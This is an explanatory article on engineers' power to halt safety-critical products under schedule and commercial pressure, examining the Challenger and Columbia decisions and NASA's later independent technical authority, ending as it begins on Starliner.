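# Engineers' authority to halt safety-critical products under organisational and financial pressure

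## What it means to have authority to halt a product

Authority to halt is the recognised power to stop, ground or hold back a product or operation for safety reasons. Engineers are often the first to see a reason to use it, because they run the tests and inspect the worn parts. In most organisations, though, the decision to proceed belongs to a manager who is also responsible for the budget, the delivery date and the customer. Engineers and managers have long disagreed over such decisions in spaceflight, offshore oil and aviation, and since 2023 they have also done so at companies that build artificial intelligence. The engineering alone seldom settles these disputes, and much depends on who may overrule whom, who pays for the delay, and what happens to the person who asked for it.

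### Four degrees of power

The weakest power is to advise. An adviser can object, but somebody else decides. Most engineers are in this position. NASA, the US space agency, makes its working-level engineers responsible for raising issues with managers and chief engineers, but its rules for spaceflight programmes give them no formal authority over technical risk.

An engineer whose sign-off is required has more power than an adviser, because they can stop the product by withholding approval, without having to persuade anyone. NASA reserves this power for its "technical authorities", a limited number of engineering, safety and medical officials whose funding does not come from the programmes they check. They must formally agree to any decision that leaves some risk to safety, and where human life is at stake, the people who will take the risk must also consent. US nuclear regulation similarly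 requires staff who check quality at a nuclear plant to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a regulations site.

Work already under way continues unless somebody stops it, and there may be no time to ask permission. The law sometimes gives everyone involved the authority to stop such work. The US offshore oil and gas rules, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), require operators to give all personnel stop-work authority, the right "without fear of reprisal" to stop a job or refuse a task that poses an imminent danger. The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey immediately. Researchers have studied in the field how often workers use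 such a right.

After a stop, someone has to decide when work resumes and on what evidence. The offshore rules give this restart authority to one person on each facility, the holder of "ultimate work authority". Work may resume when that person determines that the danger does not exist or has passed, and the decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. The worker who stopped the job does not have to agree, so the power to stop can achieve very little if the person who controls the restart is in a hurry. However, resuming requires a finding that the danger is absent, whereas a reasonable expectation of harm is enough to stop.

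### Authority on paper and in practice

A job description may give someone any of these powers, yet they may be unable to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's theory, real authority depends on who has the information. An overworked superior may leave a decision to a subordinate who knows more about it, and the subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

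Aghion and Tirole also argued that giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but takes some control away from the superior. In a safety dispute, the superior may want that control back just when the subordinate's knowledge matters most, and can overrule, bypass or punish the subordinate instead of arguing. Engineers therefore have effective authority to halt a product only if they can use it without any of these things happening to them.

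Whether an engineer is punished for trying to halt a product matters as much as whether he is overruled. *Reassessment of Role*, a March 1986 Los Angeles Times article on engineers who had raised alarms, recounted the case of Richard Parks, who worked for the contractor Bechtel on the cleanup of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1983 Parks warned that nobody had properly tested a crane that was to lift a 160-ton reactor vessel. Project managers dismissed the warning, and he made it public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered an investigation, which delayed the cleanup, and tests showed that the crane was defective. By then Parks had lost his job, and a federal investigation found that this was because he had exposed safety concerns. He delayed the lift without any formal authority over it, but an engineer who loses his job for doing so cannot do it again.

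### The burden of proof

Even when everyone agrees on who decides, the outcome can depend on whether the decider asks for proof that the product is safe or proof that it is unsafe. Suppose a valve has been tested only on warm days and has opened correctly all twenty times. Tomorrow will be freezing, and an engineer suspects that the grease will thicken and the valve will stick. Because there are no cold-weather tests, neither she nor the manager can show what the valve will do. With the same test results, the product goes ahead if the engineer has to show that the valve will stick, and waits if the manager has to show that it will open.

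The day before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, NASA officials told the contractor's engineers that they could not prove the booster seals would fail. One of those engineers still considers that burden of proof unachievable, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Harold Gehman, who chaired the accident board, also objected to making doubters prove the danger. "The burden should be on the system to prove it is safe," he said at a hearing reported by Spaceflight Now.

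I think most engineers would side with Gehman, but his principle needs a number attached.

Nobody can prove that a rocket is perfectly safe, so a firm that demanded proof would never ship anything. Somebody has to decide how small the risk must be, and that decision depends partly on what a delay costs.

### What presses against a halt

Schedule is the most visible pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reported that the goal of finishing a section of the International Space Station on time encouraged shuttle managers to keep flying after a serious foam strike, months before another foam strike led to the loss of Columbia.

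Contract negotiations can create just as much pressure. The Los Angeles Times described a June 1972 memorandum in which F. D. Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, said he expected the DC-10 airliner's cargo doors to come open in service and usually to destroy the aircraft. Convair built the plane's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas. Applegate's superior did not dispute the facts, but called the warning "an interesting legal and moral problem" because Convair was in delicate contract negotiations with McDonnell Douglas. He also noted that the door latch met the regulator's requirements. Nobody acted on Applegate's recommendations. Two years later, a cargo door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

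Other pressures are documented less often. A bonus for on-time delivery comes long before most accidents happen. A company that halts alone may lose customers to a competitor that continues, and one that depends on investors' money may run out of it before finishing the tests. Engineers also fear being fired. Three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California lost their jobs after they called the new trains and track unsafe. An accident injured five passengers a few months later, and a state investigation confirmed several of the safety problems. The engineers eventually won about $75,000 each.

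### A worked example

A sensible firm and a sensible manager can disagree about whether to delay a product, as a calculation with invented figures shows. A delay would cost the firm $10 million, and an accident would cost it $2 billion. The manager in charge would lose a $50,000 bonus by delaying, and $500,000 in pay and prospects after an accident. Assume that the delay removes the danger entirely, and that both simply compare average losses.

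Halting a product is worthwhile when the chance of an accident, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the delay. The break-even chance is therefore the cost of the delay divided by that loss.

| | Firm | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from delaying | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Loss after an accident | $2 billion | $500,000 |
| Chance of an accident above which halting pays | 0.5% | 10% |
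| Average loss from proceeding at a 2% risk | $40 million | $10,000 |

At a 2% risk of an accident, the firm should stop, since it would spend $10 million to avoid an average loss of $40 million. The manager would give up a $50,000 bonus to avoid an average loss of $10,000, so even a careful, well-informed manager has reason to proceed. Their interests conflict at any risk between 0.5% and 10%. To bring his threshold down to its own, the firm would have to cut the bonus at stake to $2,500 or make an accident cost him $10 million, which few managers could pay.

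The calculation omits several things, and the most serious is harm to people outside the firm. Suppose that an accident would also do $3 billion of damage to passengers and neighbours, none of which the firm would pay for. When everyone's losses are counted, halting is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.2%. A firm that counts only its own losses will go ahead at 0.3%, even if its managers act perfectly in its interests.

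The probability is also far less certain than the table suggests. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. If the threshold for halting is 0.5%, or 1 in 200, the engineers' figure calls for a halt while management's is well below it and allows the launch, so whoever supplies the probability largely determines the decision. Testing can rarely settle such a disagreement, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 independent trials without a failure.

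A halt can be justified even when it is probably a false alarm. If a firm halts whenever the risk of an accident is 2%, nothing would have gone wrong in 49 cases out of 50. Halting is still worth the money, because fifty halts cost $500 million and prevent, on average, one $2 billion accident, but it is hard to defend to people who have seen only the delays. At a risk of 0.1%, halting is not worth the money, because it takes a thousand halts, at $10 billion, to prevent the same accident. An engineer who cannot tell these two situations apart will cost the firm a great deal of money, and managers may stop listening to her.

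### The case for managers' final say

The table can also be used to argue against engineers. An engineer who would share the blame for an accident but loses nothing by a delay has a break-even chance of zero, so by the table she should ask for a halt however small the risk. Somebody has to weigh the delay as well, and the obvious person is the one who answers for the whole programme. Money and weeks spent on one seal are not available for another part, which may be more dangerous, and the engineer who knows the seal best may know little about that part. At NASA, even with technical authorities at work, the programme or project manager remains "ultimately responsible for the safe conduct and successful outcome" of the work, and also has cost and schedule commitments to meet.

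Nor do engineers speak with one voice. Feynman collected their estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000. Those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised the agency thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. With the invented threshold of 1 in 200, only the last of these would justify a halt. "Listen to the engineers" is poor guidance when they differ a hundredfold. (It is some guidance, all the same: management's own figure was 1 in 100,000, ten times more optimistic than even the manufacturer's engineers.)

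Giving every engineer a veto would make matters worse, because safe products would be blocked too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when each of several well-meaning people can launch an initiative on their own judgement, it goes ahead more often than it should, because only one of them has to overrate it. Armstrong (2016) noted in a reply that the reverse also applies, so where any one of many people can block a project, each should raise their estimate of its benefit. If fifty engineers each have a 2% chance of wrongly condemning a safe product, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 64%.

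Some engineers who argued for a halt and were overruled still accept that the decision belongs to management. Roger Boisjoly, who opposed the Challenger launch, testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

This argument strongly supports having one person decide, but it supports giving that role to the manager in the table less strongly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone involved cares only about the common good, which isn't true of a manager with a bonus at stake. Giving him the last word reduces false alarms, but partly because he is reluctant to halt the product, and that reluctance also leads him to dismiss real alarms.

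The harm from giving many people a veto also depends on how long a mistaken halt lasts. On an oil platform, the holder of ultimate work authority can inspect the job and restart it as soon as he finds no danger, so letting every worker stop it may do little harm. Missing a launch date can delay a project by weeks. Even then, a mistaken halt is easier to put right than a mistaken launch, which is often irreversible. Under NASA's rules for formal dissent, the parties try to settle a dispute before the work goes ahead, and a dissenter may appeal as far as the agency's head, but the manager may "proceed at risk" in the meantime. That is reasonable for a design choice that engineers can rework later. An appeal against an irreversible step is useful only if someone hears it before the manager takes that step.

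## Challenger, 1986: a contractor's advice against launch is reversed

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol built the solid-fuel motors for the shuttle's two booster rockets. Its managers reversed the advice before midnight, and NASA went ahead with the launch. Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

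Thiokol shipped each motor in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first ring across its groove and into the gap within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a dependable backup only for about the first 170 milliseconds, before the pressure bent the metal and widened the gap. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, the engineers' seal specialist, compared using it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared that a cold first ring would seal too late, when the second could no longer back it up.

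### The evening of 27 January

That afternoon Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, learned how cold the Florida night would be and called in Boisjoly and other engineers. He then telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project and was representing Thiokol at the Kennedy Space Center. McDonald obtained a forecast of 26°F for the planned launch at 9:38 a.m. According to the Rogers Commission, he told his colleagues in Utah to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, and said this should be an engineering decision, not a programme manager's.

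The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. It linked Thiokol with Kennedy and with the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. The engineers went through their charts, and Lund gave their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, then asked Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

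At that moment Thiokol had effective authority to halt the launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. The company had this power by custom more than by rule. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found no firm requirement for contractors to agree at the time of launch.

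Mulloy argued that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that a 53°F minimum might ground the shuttle until April. The two sides were also talking about different temperatures.

| Temperature | What it referred to |
|---|---|
| 53°F | The O-rings on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, and Thiokol's proposed minimum |
| 40°F | The bottom of the motor's approved range, which McDonald applied to every part and Mulloy only to the average temperature of the propellant |
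| 31°F | The lowest air temperature that NASA's launch rules allowed |
| 26°F | The air temperature forecast for the planned launch time |

The forecast was therefore below NASA's own limit for the air, as well as Thiokol's for the rings. McDonald learned of the 31°F limit only later. (In the end, ice on the pad delayed the launch by two hours, and the air warmed to about 36°F.)

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, but Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued the case again. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from earlier flights. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.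 Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then decided without the engineers. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him and that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

The managers did have technical reasons. In tests, a ring had still sealed after technicians cut an eighth of an inch out of it, which suggested that the rings could tolerate three times the worst erosion on any flight. The managers also believed that if the first ring failed to seal, the backup ring would seal the joint. But the engineers were worried that a cold ring might move too slowly to seal. Tolerating more erosion would not make a cold ring move faster, and the backup ring would help only if the leak came in the first instants.

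Thiokol rejoined the call at about 11 p.m., and Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Both sides had muted their lines during the break, so Marshall's managers had not heard Boisjoly and Thompson object. Boisjoly saw no point in objecting further once his own managers had decided.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said that in every earlier review Marshall had made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that evening the company found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail.

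### McDonald's refusal to sign

Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing. McDonald, who was sitting across from Mulloy at Kennedy, assumed that he would have to sign it and said that he would not. In the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), he said he had chosen not to sign because he thought the people in Utah, who had all the data, should make the recommendation. Newspapers had reported that his superior overruled him, which he said was "not true at all". Kilminster, his immediate superior, signed the recommendation in Utah and faxed it to Florida at about 11:45 p.m.

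McDonald's refusal to sign did not stop the launch because NASA needed a signature from Thiokol, not McDonald's specifically. Contractors usually answered such late questions orally, so there was no settled practice about who should sign. Mulloy said that he knew of no request to McDonald, and that Kilminster signed all the flight-readiness papers anyway. An engineer can stop a product by withholding a sign-off only if nobody else can give it, and here McDonald's superior could give it within the hour.

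McDonald kept arguing after the call had ended. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's approved range. He said they should cancel because of the cold O-rings, the ice on the pad, and a storm at sea that was driving off the booster recovery ships. They replied that these were not his problems, but that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. Earlier he had suggested waiting until the afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50°F. The NASA managers told him they had already rejected that because of conditions at an emergency landing site overseas.

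Before Thiokol left the line, McDonald pointed out that the second O-ring was in a better position to seal than the first. Hardy took this as an argument for launching, so the remark may have helped the case for launching. McDonald told the commission that he had meant it only as something to weigh, and that the cold made both rings worse. He also acknowledged that he had never said on the call that he opposed the launch.

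### The officials who never heard

Four senior officials told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection before the launch. They were Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters; Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager; Gene Thomas, the launch director; and Richard Smith, the director of Kennedy. Reinartz accepted that he had decided not to tell Aldrich about the objection. His deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised him early in the evening to alert Aldrich.

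Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the recovery ships. Because of the storm, NASA would probably lose the boosters' parachutes and some other parts, worth close to $1 million by McDonald's recollection. Aldrich agreed to go ahead. They did not mention the O-rings. The weather at sea was outside a limit written in the launch rules, so they had to discuss it with him. The rules set no limit for the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy regarded Thiokol's objection, which the company had since withdrawn, as a matter for his own level.

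Kilminster's signature also made it easier to pass over the dispute. At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold but that everyone now agreed, and they showed him the fax. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

Telling Aldrich or Moore might not have saved the crew. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known, but he said it after the accident. The House Committee on Science and Technology found no evidence that the outcome would have been different.

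A second dispute, on the morning of the launch, lends the committee some support. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice from the launch tower would damage the heat-shield tiles. The president of its space division told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, they softened this to say that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. Aldrich heard this directly, but went ahead after NASA's engineers had calculated that the ice would miss the shuttle. Ice did not cause the accident, but the committee reported that some of it travelled far enough to have struck the shuttle.

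So the programme manager proceeded even when he did hear a contractor's doubts. A plain recommendation not to launch might have been more effective than Rockwell's wording. The committee proposed requiring contractors to make a clear statement of readiness just before each launch.

### Thiokol's commercial position

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". There is good evidence that the company had a lot at stake. McDonald was at Marshall the week before the launch for negotiations over a subsequent contract. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology, Thiokol was in line for an incentive fee of probably about $75 million under the existing contract. The fee depended strictly on costs, although NASA could impose penalties for late deliveries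 or for an accident that the boosters caused.

These terms gave Thiokol little reason to launch that morning, since it had already delivered the boosters and an accident could cost it money. If commercial pressure affected the decision, it was probably because Thiokol wanted to keep an important customer happy while a new contract was under discussion. This is a plausible inference, but neither Lund nor Mason mentioned a contract in the testimony that the commission quoted. Lund said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, and Mason said that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him.

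The two engineers' testimony does not settle the question either. Boisjoly thought his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch, but when a commissioner asked where the pressure came from, he pointed to what the Marshall managers had said on the call. McDonald, who knew about the contract negotiations first-hand, gave the Rogers Commission the same answer and, when asked, said there had been no other pressure.

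NASA was also under pressure to reach 24 shuttle flights a year, a goal that the House committee admitted Congress had helped to create. The committee found that shuttle contracts rewarded cost and schedule much more than safety. In the contract for preparing shuttles at Kennedy, held by a different company, the incentive fee could reach 14% of the contract's value, while the separate award that took account of safety could not exceed 1%.

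### How strong was the engineers' evidence?

The engineers' best evidence was the flight of January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints, leaving soot that Boisjoly described as black as coal. In one joint, the soot extended around 110 degrees of the joint. But gas had also got past a ring on a flight the following October, at 75°F. Marshall's managers argued that if rings leaked on a warm day too, temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. When the managers asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how quickly cold rings sprang back.

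Other tests seemed to support Marshall's case. Mulloy cited two in which a ring sealed in time at 30°F, although he conceded that they used a test rig rather than a real joint. Full-size motors had also fired on the ground without a leak in air as cold as 36°F. McDonald told the meeting to disregard those firings. Thiokol had kept the motors indoors at about 70°F until six hours beforehand, and workers had repaired holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which they did not do before a flight.

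The charts omitted the flights without O-ring damage and gave O-ring temperatures for only two launches, the cold one and the warm one, both with leaks. The commission later compared all the earlier flights. The rings showed heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. Even so, the full comparison answers the objection that the October flight had leaked in warm weather much better than anything the engineers had that night.

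*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data from the flights before the accident to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. The 31°F figure is rough because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and because there was little evidence on how often the second O-ring would fail. If it is even roughly right, postponing the launch to a 60°F day would have removed most of the risk.

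The 2% risk at 60°F also raises doubts about the engineers' recommendation. It amounts to one lost crew in every 50 flights, and the risk at their proposed minimum of 53°F would have been higher. They had chosen 53°F because a shuttle had survived a launch at that temperature, but they could not show that it was safe.

### Rival explanations

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep problems to themselves and that the people who decided on the launch did not know what the engineers knew. The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Marshall should have reported the objection, but thought the main failure was that senior people had misjudged information they already had. NASA and Thiokol had known for years that the joint was defective, and engineers had briefed headquarters on it in August 1985. Nobody proposed grounding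 the fleet, and NASA kept flying while it pursued a 27-month programme of repairs.

The risk estimate favours the House committee's argument, since the joint was dangerous even on a mild day. That argument also spreads the blame more widely. The committee praised the engineers for trying to postpone the launch, but noted that Thiokol could have asked for a minimum temperature during a year of routine reviews after the January 1985 flight. Kilminster had certified the motors on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings.

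In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain how so many capable people could misjudge the joint for so long. She attributed it to a "normalisation of deviance", rejecting the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The first damaged ring surprised engineers and managers, but the shuttle returned safely and they worked out why the damage was acceptable. The next damaged ring fell within what they had already accepted. By 1986, flying with damaged seals was normal, and people could make a disastrous decision while following the rules.

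Much of the testimony fits Vaughan's account. After a seal failed in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, which should have forced a decision each time, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich found that the booster managers had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no reports of it reached him. Even Boisjoly's first chart that evening included his grounds for continuing to fly in normal weather. Vaughan's account is less persuasive on the teleconference. Lund, McDonald and Boisjoly all testified that the usual standard had been reversed that night, which is hard to reconcile with people following their normal rules. Her answer was that Marshall's culture required numerical evidence, and that the engineers had brought mostly observations.

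Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his work on graphics, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he plotted damage against temperature for every flight and extended the axis down to the forecast launch temperature. His chart made the danger look obvious, and he argued that the engineers would have won the argument if they had drawn something similar. Boisjoly co-wrote a reply, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002), which pointed out that the engineers did not have O-ring temperatures for most of the flights. It also objected that Tufte had mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures, and that his measure of damage combined erosion with blow-by, the leaking of gas past a ring, when the engineers' case rested on blow-by.

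The reply is convincing about what a few engineers could have drawn in one afternoon. It does less to excuse Thiokol and NASA, which had a year to collect the temperatures. A better chart would probably not have been enough either. McDonald did not recall anyone on the call, from either organisation, disputing that the cold made things worse. They disagreed about how much worse it made them, and about what to do when nobody could answer that.

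### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

After McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened, Thiokol moved them both to lesser roles. When this became public in May 1986, members of Congress threatened to bar the company from future NASA contracts. Thiokol relented, and by mid-June McDonald was appearing before the House Committee on Science and Technology as director of the task force verifying the motor. He later led the redesign of the joint and stayed with the company until he retired in 2001.

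Thiokol kept the booster contract after the accident. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress, and he went on extended sick leave in the summer of 1986 and never returned to the company. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988, and he spent much of the rest of his life lecturing engineers on ethics.

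## NASA after Columbia: engineers with a separate chain of command

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and broken open the front edge of the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and spent most of a week trying to get photographs of the wing, until managers cancelled the effort. After the accident, NASA gave some of its engineers a chain of command and a source of pay separate from the programmes they check. That arrangement faced a hard test in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule malfunctioned with two astronauts aboard.

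### The foam and the launch schedule

Foam had come off the same part of the tank before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted seven cases in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. If managers classed such a loss as an "in-flight anomaly", NASA's rules required somebody to fix the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers had classed every earlier case they knew of this way.

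In October 2002, foam from the shuttle Atlantis's tank hit one of the boosters, and this time managers decided not to classify the foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly". They told the tank project to find the cause but let the deadline slip until after Columbia was due home, so NASA flew two more missions with the problem unsolved, the second of them Columbia's. A halt in late 2002 would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and delayed the station's construction. By choosing a weaker classification, managers avoided a halt without anyone having to argue openly against one.

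### Three requests for pictures

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam hit Columbia's wing at about 775 feet per second, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now. The analysts who spotted the strike on 17 January had never seen such a large piece hit so late in a launch, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. The analysts' chairman asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, to get military pictures of the wing in orbit, according to the board's *Decision-making during the flight*.

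Two more requests followed on 21 January. One, from staff at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations, reached Lambert Austin, a manager at the Johnson Space Center. The other came from the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers analysing the strike. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate, warning that without better pictures the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

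On the morning of 22 January, Hale asked the military to start planning, without the permission of Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team. When Austin told her, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None did, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted pictures.

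The team's engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of their request. A contractor manager had told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", a phrase that most of the team could not define when the board asked them. The team decided it could not claim one, because it could not show that the damage was serious without the pictures. The board found that managers had made engineers prove the shuttle unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand the night before Challenger's launch.

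In a draft email, Rocha called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and cited the instruction on NASA's safety posters to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. Other team members told investigators they had feared ridicule.

Ham had her own reasons. She believed nobody could repair the wing in flight, and turning the shuttle for a photograph would have interrupted its experiments. She was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if its case for flying with foam loss was wrong. She had looked up that case and emailed her superior that it "was lousy then and still is". The board concluded that her attention had already moved from Columbia to later flights.

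Still, the engineers were asking for a photograph, which would have disrupted the mission far less than a halt. Even a small chance of finding a hole would have justified losing a few hours of experiments, provided that something could be done about the hole. NASA studied that question after the accident and found that technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch by 10 February, while Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February. The board called a rescue "challenging but feasible" if managers had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight. Ham stopped the effort to get pictures on the seventh day. By then the best chance had probably gone, and the request that could have saved the crew was the first one, which Hale took five days to act on.

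The engineers also weakened their own case. They estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model calibrated on debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia. It predicted a hole deeper than the heat-shield tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. On 24 January the team told managers that the strike did not endanger the flight, with little discussion of the assumptions behind that conclusion, so a manager who heard only that briefing had no obvious reason to overrule it.

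### The board's proposal

NASA's safety officers were supposed to question such assumptions, but they attended the meetings without challenging anyone. The agency's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures and left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this passivity partly to money. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. One official at Johnson Space Center held four overlapping roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this formal authority was not effective in practice.

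The board looked to the US Navy for a better model. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, a manager who wants to relax a safety requirement needs approval from the separate organisation that owns the requirement. The Navy's reactor programme, which divides authority in a similar way, had run for 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial ones. These examples show that organisations can split authority this way and still get their work done, but they don't isolate the effect of independence, since the Navy and the Air Force may also have had more money or more mature machines.

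The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Under this arrangement, people with no launch date to meet would have made the decision about Atlantis's foam in October 2002. According to a 2003 article by the journalist Graham Warwick, the board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

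### What NASA built

NASA adopted the separate chain of command, but spread the authority among many officials instead of giving it to one body. Under its present rules for spaceflight programmes, technical authority passes from the administrator to the chief engineer, the chief of safety and the chief medical officer at headquarters, and through the directors of the field centres to named people in each programme. A programme's chief engineer works with the programme manager every day, but answers to the centre's engineering director and is paid from a budget that the manager does not control.

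If a thruster fails to meet a requirement and the manager wants to fly with it anyway, the technical authority responsible for that requirement must approve the exception. If some danger to the crew remains, the manager can formally accept the risk only after the technical authorities agree and the astronauts, or someone who speaks for them, consent.

An engineer who disagrees with a decision can register a formal dissent, which rises in stages:

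1. The two sides write a joint paper with the facts they agree on, the case for each position and what each side recommends.
2. They send it to the next level of management, in both the programme's chain and the technical one if both are involved, and notify the level above.
3. The managers at that level decide, put their decision on record and give it to the dissenter.
4. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal again, as far as the administrator, whose decision is final.

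When time is short, the two sides can make their case orally and write it up later.

These rules would have helped Rocha by obliging managers to answer a formal dissent in writing. He sent his request through Johnson's engineering directorate, which was outside the shuttle programme, and the board found that this made it look less urgent. The directorate could pass on the request but could not make the programme answer it. Rocha would still have had to file a dissent, however, and he might not have done so, since he had been unwilling to send an email over his superiors' heads.

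The scheme gives engineers less power than the board proposed. The board wanted a body with no stake in any programme, but a centre director runs a centre that depends on programmes for much of its work. The programme manager also keeps final responsibility and need not wait for an appeal. A reasonable argument for NASA's version is that engineers who work with the hardware every day are likely to notice more than reviewers at headquarters would. However, those engineers also work to the programme's deadlines and have friends in it.

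In either design, the administrator would make the final decision, and has to answer to the White House and Congress for delays and costs. Engineers with a separate chain of command can get a technical objection to the administrator intact, but the administrator can still reject it.

### Starliner, 2024

NASA hired two companies, Boeing and SpaceX, to carry astronauts to the space station, so that it would not depend on one. It bought the flights as a service and left much of the engineering to the companies. Investigators later concluded that this "hands-off contract approach" had limited what NASA knew about the development of Boeing's Starliner, according to SpaceQ (2026), a Canadian space news site.

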